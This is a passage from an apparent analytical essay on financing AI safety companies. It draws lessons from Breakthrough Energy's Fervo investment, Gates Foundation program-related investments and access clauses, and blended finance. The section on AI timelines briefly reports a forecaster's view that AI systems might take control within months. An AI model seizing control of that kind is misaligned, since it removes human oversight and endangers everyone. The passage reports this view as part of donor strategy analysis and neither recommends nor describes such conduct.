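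Breakthrough probably couldn't have sold at $27, because Fervo's earlier investors had agreed not to sell for 180 days, a period that ran into November. Gaddy and colleagues valued listed companies at the offer price, so their method would have recorded the 2.8x. They warned that this made returns look too good for biofuel companies such as KiOR, which listed in 2011 and went bankrupt three years later.

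Fervo's first commercial unit, a 33-megawatt plant, began operating on 30 September 2026, ahead of the date in its contract, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026). This was the company's most important technical milestone, but its shares fell to their October low within a few weeks. An investor whose fund had to wind up in October would have received the low price despite the milestone.

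Breakthrough's main holding is another 11.5 million shares, which probably belong to the first fund. They were worth $311 million at the listing price and would be worth about $155 million at $13.50. At the lower value, the first fund would need more than six such holdings just to return its $1 billion.

The prospectus also shows that the later rounds were crowded. The Select fund bought less than 4% of the preferred shares that Fervo issued in 2025 and 2026. The oil company Devon Energy and two other investment firms owned more of Fervo than Breakthrough did. Any strong case for Breakthrough's additionality has to rest on its earlier investment, made when fewer people believed in the technology.

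### From net zero to "venture-scale returns"

*BEV to invest $1 billion in clean energy technologies* (Krueger, 2016) reports that Breakthrough's investors described their goal as bringing global emissions close to zero. The fund would make "risk-tolerant investments" in zero-carbon energy, food and products (ExchangeMonitor, *Breakthrough Energy Launches $1 Billion Venture Fund*, 2016). The climate still came first in Cabot's 2023 slides, which described a fund for companies that would lead the world to net-zero emissions and help avoid the worst effects of climate change.

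Guidero begins his 2026 letter with the size of industrial markets. He writes that Breakthrough backs companies in essential industries "to deliver venture-scale returns", and that it set out a decade ago to create extraordinary economic opportunities for investors. He mentions decarbonisation once and never uses the words "climate" or "emissions".

Breakthrough may have changed its language more than its investments. The letter is addressed to investors, who want to hear about money, and the companies it lists would have fitted the 2016 strategy. Cabot had already written "Returns = Impact" on one slide in 2023, although he turned it into a question on the next. The theory behind the equation is that clean products will replace dirty ones only if they are cheaper, and that companies selling cheaper products will also make money.

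That theory works better for climate technology than for AI safety. Each extra megawatt that Fervo sells can displace some fossil fuel, so sales and benefits tend to grow together. An AI testing company could increase its sales by making its tests quicker and easier to pass.

The change in investors may also have influenced the language. Breakthrough began with billionaires who could do as they liked with their money, and its investors now include institutions. Barber and colleagues found that investors with legal limits on pursuing non-financial goals were less willing to give up returns. A safety fund that starts with committed donors and later raises money from pension funds could face similar pressure.

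Gates has also shifted his emphasis, arguing in *A new approach for the world's climate strategy* for focusing on human welfare even more than on temperatures or emissions. In March 2025, Breakthrough Energy, the wider organisation around the fund, cut its policy staff, though two years earlier Cabot had listed global advocacy alongside investment as part of its work.

Even when a fund backs only products able to win on price, its companies can benefit from policy. Fervo's chief executive, Tim Latimer, told Fortune (2026) that lower costs would soon make its power the cheapest available even without tax credits, but Congress had kept those credits for geothermal energy in 2025 while cutting them short for wind and solar. AI safety companies may depend on policy even more, so a funder that drops policy work to focus on investing could weaken its own portfolio.

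Other climate investors are also reconsidering their approach. The Climate Capital Reset Project held confidential interviews with 150 people in the field, mainly in North America. Net Zero Investor's *Whispered truths* reports that the project concluded the strategies of 2015–2025 won't work in the next decade. Investors are short of cash because their existing holdings are hard to sell, and the project warned that this could leave climate technologies stranded halfway to commercial use. Investors who remain committed now check how much of a manager's money has gone into companies, and they increasingly prefer small specialist firms to large general ones.

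The interviews also revealed impatience inside institutions. Dan Firger, who worked on the study, said that managers with short-term career goals avoid long-term risks even when their employers tell them to take some. A twenty-year fund can't do much about this if its managers expect to be judged, or to leave, within five years.

### Three meanings of patience

People use "patient capital" for at least three different things, and a fund can have one without the others:

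- **A long fund life** is a contract term. It sets the date by which managers must return the money, but lets them return it sooner.
- **Acceptance of slow growth** is a view about returns. The investor will back a company whose value is likely to rise more slowly than a commercial investor would require.
- **Willingness to hold** is a decision that investors make when they could sell or walk away. They keep their shares, and perhaps put in more money, because they still believe in the company.

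Acumen's capital is patient in all three senses. Breakthrough has a long fund life and has stayed invested in Fervo through several funding rounds, but it doesn't advertise slow growth. It hopes that companies that take longer will also become much larger.

They have to become very large because returns compound. The table shows what an investor needs from a company to earn 15% a year and what a fivefold gain is worth at different dates.

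| Years until sale | Multiple needed to earn 15% a year | Yearly return if the investment grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0x | 38% |
| 10 | 4.0x | 17% |
| 20 | 16.4x | 8% |

A fivefold gain is an excellent return over five years but an ordinary one over twenty. Investors who wait longer therefore accept a concessionary return unless the final value grows enough to make up for the delay. They also pay more in fees. A manager who charged the usual 2% of commitments each year would take 40% of commitments over twenty years, twice as much as over ten, though many managers lower their fees in later years.

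A long fund life helps most when a company is close to success but nobody will buy its shares at a fair price. It helps much less when the company lacks customers or needs more money than its investors have. Breakthrough Energy now describes its companies' main obstacle as the gap between venture capital and the much larger sums that pay for infrastructure. Lenders want proven technology and signed customer contracts before they will finance a plant, but the company needs the plant to prove the technology, so somebody has to accept the risk of the first plant however long the fund lasts.

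### Fund length and AI timelines

A twenty-year fund that opens in early 2027 would close in 2047, and recent forecasts have strengthened many donors' view that the important decisions will come long before then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

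Their main new evidence was an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

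The forecast changed this much in three months, so it could change again. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take control within 6–12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical of such short timelines.

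All of these dates are early compared with Breakthrough's schedule. Nearly nine years passed between its first investment and Fervo's first commercial unit. An AI safety fund that made its first investment in early 2027 and moved at the same pace would have its first comparable success in late 2035.

**The case against a long fund** starts with that delay. A safety tool that arrives after AI systems have become too capable to control may be worthless, and so may the profit from selling it. A long fund life also lets managers choose slow projects. The MIT results suggest that most AI safety companies don't need the extra time, because they mainly write software, and software companies were the only cleantech companies that made money on an ordinary venture schedule. A donor who expects the decisive period to begin in 2027 would probably do better with a grant or a purchase that pays for useful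 work now.

**A long fund** could be useful because the forecasts may be wrong, or may prompt people to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume no major slowdown, but they urge the industry to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. A pause or agreement would give safety researchers more time and make some slow projects more valuable. An international limit on AI development would require ways to check where powerful chips are and how they are used. Hardware verification companies may need years to develop these checks and get manufacturers to adopt them.

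A donor who is unsure which case to believe can use a simple calculation to compare a testing tool that takes one year to build with a hardware project that takes eight. In this example, both cost the same and are useful only if finished before AI outperforms top experts. For a donor with short timelines, the chance that the one-year tool arrives in time is about 50%, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range. The other chances in the table are illustrative.

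| Donor's view | One-year tool is in time | Eight-year project is in time | How much more useful the slow project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 50% | 10% | 5.0 times |
| Long timelines | 95% | 60% | 1.6 times |
| Evenly split between the two | 72.5% | 35% | 2.1 times |

A donor evenly split between the two views should back the slow project if it would do slightly more than twice as much good when finished in time. This threshold is closer to the one for long timelines than to the one for short timelines, because most of the slow project's chance of being useful comes from the scenario in which AI develops slowly. Short timelines are therefore a reason to demand more from slow projects, but not to reject them all. The threshold would be lower if safety work remained useful after AI had overtaken the experts, or if AI tools let the project finish in less than eight years.

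The donor can make that bet without a twenty-year fund, because individuals and foundations that buy shares directly can hold them for as long as they like. If several donors prefer to invest through a fund, they could require the managers to invest all the money within a year or two, mainly in companies whose work would be useful within that time. They could still let the managers keep the shares for twenty years. This would protect a good company from a forced sale to an AI developer without giving the managers a reason to start slowly.

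## Foundation investments with access conditions: the Gates Foundation

Breakthrough Energy Ventures can expect its impact to grow with its companies' sales, but the Gates Foundation often can't, because the people most at risk from malaria or tuberculosis can't pay much for a vaccine. So when the foundation buys shares in a drug company, it also asks for a global access agreement, a binding promise to make the resulting products available and affordable in poor countries. AI safety donors could ask companies for similar promises.

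### The legal test for a program-related investment

US private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their endowments each year, and program-related investments (PRIs) count towards that. PRIs are also exempt from a 10% tax on investments that put a foundation's charitable purposes at risk, as the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* explains. The US Treasury's rules in the Federal Register (2016) set three conditions:

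- The primary purpose is charitable, and the foundation would not have made the investment otherwise.
- Earning income or a capital gain is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

A PRI can still make a lot of money, because the second condition is about the foundation's purpose. One sign of that purpose is whether investors who wanted only profit would have accepted the same terms. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foundation that could earn a high return buys shares in a recycling company on the same terms as the first investors. The purchase qualifies because the company had tried to raise the money elsewhere and failed. In another, a foundation buys shares in a drug company's subsidiary to get the subsidiary to develop a vaccine for a disease of poor countries. The subsidiary must sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can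 afford and publish its research promptly, but it can charge other customers the market price.

Suppose a foundation makes a $10 million PRI and later gets $9 million back. The $10 million counts towards its payout when it invests, but it must give away the returned $9 million within a year, as Brest explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The foundation can therefore use the returned money twice, but it can't give less overall. Fewer than 0.5% of US foundations make PRIs, according to ImpactAlpha's *Program-related investments don’t have to be so hard, or so rare*.

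The Treasury accepts scientific research in the public interest as a charitable purpose, so shares in an alignment research company could probably qualify as a program-related investment. A foundation that joined Goodfire's $150 million round on ordinary terms would have had a weaker case, since many profit-seeking investors accepted those terms. Getting the company to promise something the other investors hadn't asked for, such as publishing safety research, would have strengthened its case. Individual donors investing their own money don't have to pass this test.

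### The Strategic Investment Fund

The foundation began making PRIs in 2009 with a $400 million pilot. It raised the limit to $1.5 billion by 2016 and about $2 billion by 2018, when it renamed the team the Strategic Investment Fund. The fund's size was $2.5 billion by 2021. The 2016 figure was a ceiling on the money at risk at any one time, so the fund can hold much less than its stated size.

The fund buys shares, makes loans and gives guarantees, some of which promise manufacturers a minimum sales volume. *Can the Gates Foundation Make Markets Work for the Poor?* (Bank and Price, 2016) lists 20 share purchases worth more than $200 million, 11 loans worth more than $100 million and 12 guarantees worth nearly $600 million. Fourteen of the investments, worth $167 million, were in biotechnology companies.

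The foundation valued its PRIs at $572 million at the end of 2025 (Gates Foundation, *Consolidated Financial Statements*), down from $934 million two years earlier (Gates Foundation, 2025). It put $133 million into PRIs in 2025 and got $10 million back from sales and repayments. Its charitable support that year was $8.47 billion (Gates Foundation, *Annual Report 2025*), so even one of the best-known foundation investors uses PRIs as a small supplement to grants.

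The foundation originally expected to lose about 10% of its PRI capital. By 2016, it had lost everything it put into one biotechnology company and made 17 times its money on another. The whole portfolio gained $689 million in 2020 and 2021, then lost $293 million in 2024 and 2025.

To stop staff from treating investments as free money, the foundation also normally charges the expected loss on each deal to the grant budget of the programme that wants it. Investment staff estimate the loss before the deal is made. In 2014, for example, the foundation agreed to provide $15 million to bKash, a mobile payments company in Bangladesh. It made a $4 million grant for work that would help poor customers but add little to the business, and bought $11 million of shares. It expected to lose half of the $11 million, so it charged the programme $5.5 million for the shares as well as the $4 million grant.

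An AI safety funder could copy this rule. Staff would then have to budget for the sacrifice from the break-even calculation and compare it with the grants they could make instead.

### How a deal works

In 2014 the foundation wanted a reliable supply of an unusual laboratory mouse. Kymab, a company in Cambridge, England, had developed mice that make human antibodies, which are useful for testing vaccines. Kymab also faced a patent lawsuit, and other investors were reluctant to pay its legal bills. The foundation examined the risk and decided to invest. Dennis Price described the deal in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, as part of a series that the foundation helped produce. Together with the foundation's usual terms, it shows how the parts fit together:

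1. **Share purchase.** The foundation bought $20 million of Kymab's shares. The Wellcome Trust, Kymab's founding investor, bought the same amount.
2. **Side letter.** The foundation and Kymab signed a separate contract containing the charitable terms. Side letters are common in private investment, because they let one investor add terms without rewriting everyone else's agreement.
3. **Global access agreement.** Kymab promised that any vaccine discovered with the foundation's funding would be affordable in developing countries. It could still sell cancer drugs, or sell anything in rich countries, at whatever price it liked.
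4. **Rights to the technology.** The foundation's usual terms entitle it to the patents and other rights it needs to continue a project with another partner if the company breaks its promises.
5. **Right to withdraw.** If Kymab departed from its charitable commitments, it had to buy back the foundation's shares.
6. **Project grants.** The foundation granted Kymab another $3.65 million for research on malaria and other diseases that offered little profit.

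These access promises can outlast the investment. In 2012 the foundation bought $5 million of shares in Genocea, an American vaccine company, as part of a $30 million round. It sold them for $4.7 million in 2015, after Genocea went public. The promises stayed in force, and the side letter would also have protected them if another company had bought Genocea.

However, a promise about price is useful only if there is a product to sell. Genocea's malaria research was long delayed because the company couldn't get enough samples from other laboratories. It eventually found a group of molecules that might be useful in a future vaccine.

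### Shares or a grant?

Andrew Farnum, who ran the fund in 2018, gave a rule for choosing between shares and grants in an interview for *How Gates' Strategic Investment Fund gets companies to take on global health* (Cheney, 2018). If the foundation helps pay for a general technology that could also produce cancer drugs, it buys shares, because the work makes the company more valuable and the foundation should share in the gain. If it wants a drug for a disease found only in poor countries, it makes a grant, because the company has no commercial reason to do the work.

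Shares also come with rights that grantmakers rarely get. The foundation can send an observer to board meetings or require its approval before the company is sold. Brest thinks managers tend to take obligations to investors more seriously than those to grantmakers. In Kymab's case, the foundation expected to need the mice later for HIV and typhoid research, and worried that the company might refuse those projects even if offered more grants.

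But owning shares mainly gives the foundation an interest in the company's profits. The company's duty to poor patients comes from the side letter, and a grant agreement can contain the same duty. The foundation now includes access terms to some extent in all its grants. It has made more than 1,000 grants to companies, worth about $3.7 billion, several times the value of its current PRIs.

Other investors worry that access terms will divert a young company's staff and money from its most profitable products. Larry Mohr, a venture capitalist who invested alongside the foundation in an education technology company, compared the foundation to corporate investors whose objectives are "totally unrelated to the company". The education company drifted from its target customers to meet the foundation's charitable requirements. Julie Sunderland, the fund's first director, acknowledged that "bad impact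 investing has the potential to destroy good companies".

Genocea's investors were easier to persuade. The foundation's money added to what they were already providing, and they saw its interest as a sign that the technology was good. Access terms probably meet the least resistance when the charitable work also tests or improves the company's main product. For example, an AI safety company might welcome money to try its monitoring tool on open models but resist a demand to spend a third of its staff time on research that no customer wants.

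### A vaccine at $2 a dose

The foundation's clearest success with access conditions came from a grant. In 2008 the foundation began working with the Serum Institute of India, a large manufacturer of low-cost vaccines, on a vaccine against pneumococcal bacteria, which cause pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries already had one, but it wasn't designed for the strains common in poorer countries. The grant required the Serum Institute to make the new vaccine affordable.

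In 2020, UNICEF agreed to buy the vaccine for poorer countries at $2 a dose, 43% less than before. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in those countries, expects it to prevent the deaths of about 50,000 young children a year in India alone. Connie Collingsworth of the Gates Foundation reported these results in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

It's hard to tell how much of the price cut came from the access terms. The Serum Institute already made money by selling large quantities cheaply, so a promise of low prices fitted its business. BioNTech and CureVac were a harder test of access terms, because rich countries were competing for their vaccines.

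### The COVID-19 test

CureVac and BioNTech are German companies that work with mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine causes the body to make a harmless piece of a virus, and scientists can quickly adapt the method to a new disease. In March 2015 the foundation committed $52 million to CureVac, mainly for a production facility (Gates Foundation, *BMGF and CureVac Collaborate to Accelerate the Development of Transformative Vaccine Technology*, 2015). BioNTech (2019) announced that September that the foundation would buy $55 million of the company's shares to support HIV and tuberculosis programmes. Grants could bring the total to $100 million.

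A few months later, the pandemic began. BioNTech and its American partner, Pfizer, produced the first COVID-19 vaccine that US regulators authorised. CureVac also developed one, but it never reached the market.

Poor countries were supposed to get vaccines through COVAX, an international scheme that the foundation supported. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. By 10 June of that year it had delivered fewer than 82 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19 test*. Low-income countries had received only 0.3% of all doses given worldwide.

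A foundation spokesman told ImpactAlpha that the foundation had invested in BioNTech and CureVac before the pandemic, and that the access agreements "do not cover COVID-19 infection as a target condition". He also said the BioNTech investment was unrelated to the company's COVID-19 work. The foundation had separately committed more than $1.8 billion to the pandemic response.

ImpactAlpha called the agreements toothless and argued that they had left campaigners without leverage when they most needed it. It noted that the foundation had cited such voluntary agreements when arguing against a vaccine patent waiver. It also questioned whether investments that failed to deliver access still served a charitable purpose, as tax law requires.

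The tax argument is the weakest part of this criticism. The BioNTech investment was meant to support work on HIV and tuberculosis, and that work has continued. BioNTech's *Annual Report 2025* still lists vaccine candidates for both diseases and credits the foundation with funding the tuberculosis one. The criticism of the contracts' scope is much stronger, because the foundation helped pay for technology that could be used against many diseases but secured access for only some of them.

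Even a broader promise might have achieved little if it had covered only price, because poor countries also needed a guaranteed share of production. In January 2021, Pfizer and BioNTech agreed to sell COVAX up to 40 million doses, with a not-for-profit price for 92 poorer countries (Pfizer, 2021). That was only 2% of COVAX's target for the year. Rich countries outbid COVAX for early supplies, and India stopped exporting the vaccines COVAX was relying on. That June, the US government was expected to announce that it would provide 500 million Pfizer-BioNTech doses, more than twelve times as many as in the January agreement.

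The foundation's investments did very well. Its PRIs brought in $585 million in 2021, up from $103 million in 2020, according to the Gates Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2021. Only $11 million of this was repaid loan principal. Most of the rest came from shares and fund stakes that had cost about $91 million, and the foundation got back roughly six times that amount. The accounts don't name the companies, but BioNTech probably accounted for a large part of the money, since it was worth more than $25 billion by November 2020.

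The foundation has since changed how it negotiates. In 2021 it set up a team of industry and legal experts to handle licensing terms with companies. Collingsworth wrote that access commitments now often include a minimum number of products the company must supply, which would help with shortages like the one COVAX faced. She didn't mention any change to the range of diseases the agreements cover.

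### What the contracts needed

The Gates Foundation could have asked for access to any vaccine made with the technology during an international health emergency, whatever the disease. But the company's other investors would have wanted more in return, because a pandemic vaccine may be the most valuable product a company ever makes.

A company's earlier contracts can also limit what it promises an investor. The CureVac agreement, signed in February 2015, made the foundation's share purchase conditional on access commitments. But a clause published in Law Insider's *Common use of Global Access Commitments Clause in Contracts* gave priority to rights over certain diseases that CureVac had already granted to another organisation. An AI safety donor should therefore ask whether a company has already promised a developer exclusive use of its tools.

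An access commitment triggered only by the sale of the company is easy to avoid, because the company can sell the technology instead. In 2024, CureVac transferred full rights to its influenza and COVID-19 vaccine candidates to the drug company GSK for €400 million upfront and up to €1.05 billion more, according to Baker McKenzie (2024). CureVac remained independent. The following year, BioNTech offered to buy the whole company (BioNTech's *Offer to Exchange/Prospectus* (2025)). A good clause would cover both kinds of deal by binding whoever ends up with the technology.

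**Enforcement.** The right to withdraw is weaker than it sounds, because a failing company can't afford to buy back its shares and a very successful one would happily do so at the price the investor originally paid. The foundation's $55 million investment in BioNTech was equal to about 0.2% of the company's value in November 2020. A licence to use the technology is a more serious threat, because it lets somebody else do the work.

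The foundation enforces its terms when it has leverage. When Root Capital, a nonprofit that lends to farm businesses, broke the terms of a loan, the foundation imposed new restrictions until Root Capital improved its financial controls. An investor can keep some leverage by paying in instalments, as the foundation did with CureVac.

An early investor loses bargaining power when larger funders arrive. In January 2020, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which the Gates Foundation co-founded, gave Moderna a grant to start work on its COVID-19 vaccine. The US government then provided far more money without requiring fair access. Michael Sheldrick of the campaign group Global Citizen said that any earlier commitment to equal access was abandoned.

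CEPI hadn't made access a condition of its early grants either. Its head, Richard Hatchett, said he would do the same again because leaving out the condition let projects start quickly. AI safety donors with short timelines may face the same choice between speed and better terms.

Large public buyers don't necessarily ask for access. The European Commission's contract for CureVac's vaccine left all the intellectual property with the company, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *The European Commission-Curevac Advance Purchase Contract for a COVID-19 Vaccine*. The contract also prevented EU countries from donating doses outside Europe without CureVac's consent, according to Medicines Law & Policy. An early donor therefore needs either a promise of access that later funders can't remove or enough influence to persuade those funders to ask for access too.

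### An access clause for an AI safety company

A donor buying shares in an AI safety company could ask it to promise to publish its safety findings, give outside researchers access to its tools, or offer those tools to every AI developer on fair terms. The table shows how well each promise would hold up if the company were bought or changed its product.

| Promise | If an AI developer buys the company | If the company changes its product |
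|---|---|---|
| Publish safety findings | Published work stays public, but the buyer can end the research | A company selling routine compliance checks may find little worth publishing |
| Give outside researchers access | The buyer may restrict access on security grounds | Researchers may have access only to an old tool that nobody updates |
| Offer the tool to all developers | The buyer may want to keep it from rivals | The company may put its best methods into a new tool that the promise doesn't cover |

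A promise to publish is the easiest to keep, because a new owner can't take back what is already public. But the company would need to be allowed some delay. In the Treasury's vaccine example, the subsidiary can secure its patents before it publishes. A testing company could similarly give a developer 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

Access for researchers is harder to promise. A company can share its own tools, but it can't share a client's AI model without the client's permission. Some tools could also help attackers, so the company would have to check who was using them.

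The promise to serve all developers is the closest equivalent to a global access agreement, and a buyout would severely test it. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows that a buyout could happen. If a leading developer bought the best interpretability tool and kept it to itself, its own models might become safer while everyone else's became harder to check.

To avoid the gap that COVID-19 exposed, the clause should describe what the technology does instead of naming a product. It could cover any method the company develops for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models, and bind anyone who buys or licenses that method. If the owner stopped offering it, the donor would receive the code and the right to pass it to a nonprofit. This transfer should be easier than moving a vaccine to another manufacturer, because the nonprofit wouldn't need a factory. But it would still need people who understood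 the code, and they might all work for the buyer.

Such a clause can cost the other shareholders more than the donor is investing. Suppose a start-up is worth $10 million and has a 10% chance of being sold to an AI developer. The developer would pay $100 million for exclusive use of the start-up's tool, but only $70 million if it had to keep serving rivals. The clause then lowers the expected sale proceeds by 10% × $30 million = $3 million, before discounting for the time until the sale. A donor investing $1 million can't assume the founders will accept that loss. They might agree because they share the donor's aims, or the donor might have to pay more for the shares or add a grant.

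One access agreement already covers a medical AI product. The Gates Foundation put $5 million into Philips's work on portable ultrasound devices that use AI to identify high-risk pregnancies. In return, Philips agreed to collect data from women in both low-income and rich countries, so that the AI would work well for both groups. Because this commitment affects how Philips builds the product, much of the benefit should survive even if another company later takes over the devices.

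An AI safety donor could use the same approach by paying a testing company to develop and publish tests for freely available models as well as its clients' models. The company would have to finish that work before receiving the last instalment, so a later buyer couldn't undo it. The donor could do this with a grant instead of buying shares, which would avoid any argument over what the company is worth.

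Shares make more sense when the donor wants influence over what happens to the whole technology. The best time to ask for conditions is in the first funding round, when the company needs the money and a buyout still seems unlikely. A fund that invests only $100,000 in each company will have little bargaining power on its own, but several safety funds could adopt a standard clause. Founders would then know what to expect, and would find it harder to avoid the clause by going to another safety investor.

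## Catalytic capital: does concessionary money draw in commercial money?

The access terms that the Gates Foundation asks for can put other investors off. Some donors instead accept worse terms than everyone else so that commercial investors will join. Money on such terms is called catalytic capital, and a deal that combines it with commercial money is called blended finance. Governments and foundations have used both for decades to steer private money towards poor countries and clean energy. If a donor puts in $1 million and other investors add $10 million, the donor may not deserve credit for all $11 million of useful work, because the others might have invested anyway.

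### Leverage ratios and crowding in

A leverage ratio is other investors' money divided by the funder's own, and a funder can calculate it from a list of who invested. Crowding in means causing commercial investors to put in money they would otherwise have kept out. This is much harder to establish, because it depends on what those investors would have done without the funder.

Suppose a safety start-up raises $1 million from a donor and $10 million from commercial investors. The donor can report a ratio of ten to one in every row of this table.

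| What would have happened without the donor | Extra commercial money | Extra money for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial investors would have supplied all $11m | −$1m | $0 |
| They would have supplied $10m | $0 | $1m |
| They would have supplied $6m | $4m | $5m |
| The round would have collapsed | $10m | $11m |

In the top row, the donor's only effect was that a commercial investor bought $1 million less in shares. Several funders can also claim credit for the same money. If four foundations each put $1 million into a round alongside $10 million of commercial money, each can report a ratio of ten to one, and together they will have claimed credit for $40 million.

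Ratios based on later funding rounds are even weaker evidence that concessionary money drew in commercial money, because the easiest way to get a high ratio is to buy into companies that other investors already want. Acumen's ratio was 11 to one for off-grid energy and three to one for farming, but commercial investors' preference for solar power could explain the whole difference. Fervo's stock market listing raised 76 times what Breakthrough's Select fund had put in, but the fund had joined rounds that already had many investors.

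A donor can still have a good reason to join a large round if its money might decide whether the whole round goes ahead. In the original break-even example, investing $1 million cost the donor $0.4 million. Investing that $1 million in an $11 million round therefore beats a $0.4 million grant if the chance of being decisive is above 3.6% (0.4 / 11). If half of the commercial money would otherwise have gone to other safety companies, the threshold rises to 6.7% (0.4 / 6). With thresholds this low, a donor could use almost any plausible story to justify investing, and no donor can reliably tell a 7% chance from a 2% one.

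Funders don't agree on how to count the private money they mobilise. The IFC estimated that it mobilised $20 billion in 2016, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the figure closer to $5 billion, according to Devex's *New report casts doubt on World Bank billions to trillions agenda*. Convergence, a network for blended finance, calculates a ratio of 0.9 if money from development banks counts as public and 3.8 if it counts as private. *Evaluation Study of Blended Finance for Development* (Rand, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites those two ratios as a warning against comparing ratios from different sources.

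### MacArthur's 24 to one

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, started a catalytic capital programme in 2019 with the Rockefeller Foundation and Omidyar Network. MacArthur has committed $128.5 million of its own to funds working on climate, health, jobs and other causes. Two of its portfolio managers, Coustan and Champion (2026), report in *Measuring the Impact of MacArthur's C3 Investments* that this money mobilised $3.1 billion, 24 times as much. They also published enough detail to calculate several other ratios for the same portfolio.

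| Money counted | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure plus later funding for the companies in the portfolio | $6.1bn | about 47x |
| Headline figure: other money in the funds, plus the same managers' later funds | $3.1bn | 24x |
| Only funds where MacArthur judged its influence to be high | $1.3bn | 10x |
| The same, without the SDG Loan Fund | $232m | 2.7x |

MacArthur chose not to claim the 47x because it thought its influence on the companies' later funding was indirect or, in some cases, irrelevant. The SDG Loan Fund, which finances development projects in emerging markets, accounts for most of the difference between 10x and 2.7x. It raised $1.1 billion, and Coustan and Champion believe this would have been impossible without MacArthur's $25 million guarantee. If they are right, that was a very good use of a guarantee. But a donor planning one or two deals can't count on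 finding a similar one, so 2.7x is a more realistic starting point.

Even the 2.7x depends on MacArthur's own judgement of its influence. MacArthur considered when it had committed, whether other investors had offered similar terms, and what the fund managers told it. Managers who have received a foundation's money, and may want more, have a reason to describe that money as essential. Coustan and Champion accept that nobody can be certain what led the other investors to invest.

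Much of the other money wasn't commercial either. Other foundations invested in all but two of the funds, and MacArthur would only consider proposals that had a matching commitment of catalytic capital. So part of the 24x is money from other philanthropists. An AI safety donor who brings in a second safety donor may be moving money that would have gone to a different safety project.

### How the tools work

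**First-loss capital** absorbs losses before other investors' money does. The $100 million venture fund in the opening section returned $200 million to its limited partners, but would have returned only $65 million without its one large success. Suppose a donor supplies $20 million of the $100 million, gets nothing until the other investors have recovered their $80 million, and never gets back more than $20 million. If the fund has its large success, the other investors receive $180 million, or 2.25 times their investment instead of 2.0 times. If it doesn't, they receive all $65 million, or 0.81 times their investment instead of 0.65 times, and the donor loses the full $20 million.

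The other investors do better in both cases, but they still lose money in the bad one. First-loss capital protects them much better in a pool of loans than in a single start-up. If borrowers default on 10% of a $100 million pool and repay nothing on those loans, the donor loses $10 million and the other lenders lose nothing. But a start-up often fails completely, and then the donor loses its $20 million and the other investors lose their $80 million.

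A **guarantee** is a promise to repay a lender part of what it loses. Suppose a bank lends a company $1 million, a donor guarantees half the loan, and there is a 10% chance that the company defaults and the bank recovers nothing. The donor's expected payout is 10% × $500,000 = $50,000. A donor who sets aside only that amount can report $20 of lending for every dollar reserved, but a default would cost the donor $500,000. Governments can take such risks because they have many guarantees and can cover a bad year from taxes. Denmark's guarantee facility, for example, could guarantee up to 2 billion kroner, and the government budgeted 145 million kroner over three years for subsidies, advice and administration. A small foundation with one guarantee should reserve the full amount it has guaranteed.

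Guarantors normally cover only part of the loss, so that the bank still has a reason to check the borrower. Rand and colleagues describe research linking some overly generous schemes to higher default rates.

Investing early can also be catalytic, even without concessionary terms. In six of its first 11 investments, MacArthur bought the same kind of stake as everyone else but committed sooner, when the fund might still have failed to reach a workable size. One was $5 million for the Prime Impact Fund, which raised $47.5 million and backed 16 young climate companies. Its managers then raised $239 million for a successor, Azolla. Another was $7.5 million for a fund backing companies that serve low-income Americans. That fund grew from $30 million to $55 million, and its managers raised $111.5 million for the next one. MacArthur hoped for these successor funds, but they don't prove that its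 money was decisive, because managers who do well commonly raise larger funds.

Early money can also pay for a technology's first full-sized plant. ImpactAlpha's *More than two dozen limited partners backing FOAK climate tech funds* reports that the BlackRock Foundation gave $100 million to Breakthrough Energy Catalyst, which speeds up the commercial use of technologies such as green hydrogen. Companies including Microsoft and American Airlines joined it.

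### Evidence from poor countries

The best-known estimates of leverage in poor countries come from ODI, a British think tank. According to the campaign group Oil Change International (2025), ODI found in 2019 that development banks mobilised 75 cents of private money per public dollar in low- and middle-income countries, but only 37 cents in low-income ones. Governments had hoped to turn billions in public money into trillions in private investment, but ODI's *Blended finance in the poorest countries* (Attridge and Engen, 2019) concluded that "billions-to-billions" was more plausible.

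Private money mobilised by official development finance has since grown, staying near $50 billion a year from 2018 to 2021 and reaching $70 billion in 2023, according to the OECD's *Principle 2 design blended finance to increase the mobilisation of commercial finance*. But commercial investors joined most readily in places where they were already fairly comfortable. More than 90% of the money that Rand and colleagues could assign to a country went to middle-income countries, and only about 5% to the poorest.

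All of these figures are leverage ratios or totals, so they can't show how much money would have come anyway. *Mobilization Effects of Multilateral Development Banks* (Broccolini, Lotti and colleagues, 2019) is one of the most careful attempts to find out. It covers 21,373 syndicated loans (large loans shared by several lenders) to companies in 117 developing countries between 1993 and 2017. Multilateral development banks, which are owned by groups of governments, took part in about 9% of them.

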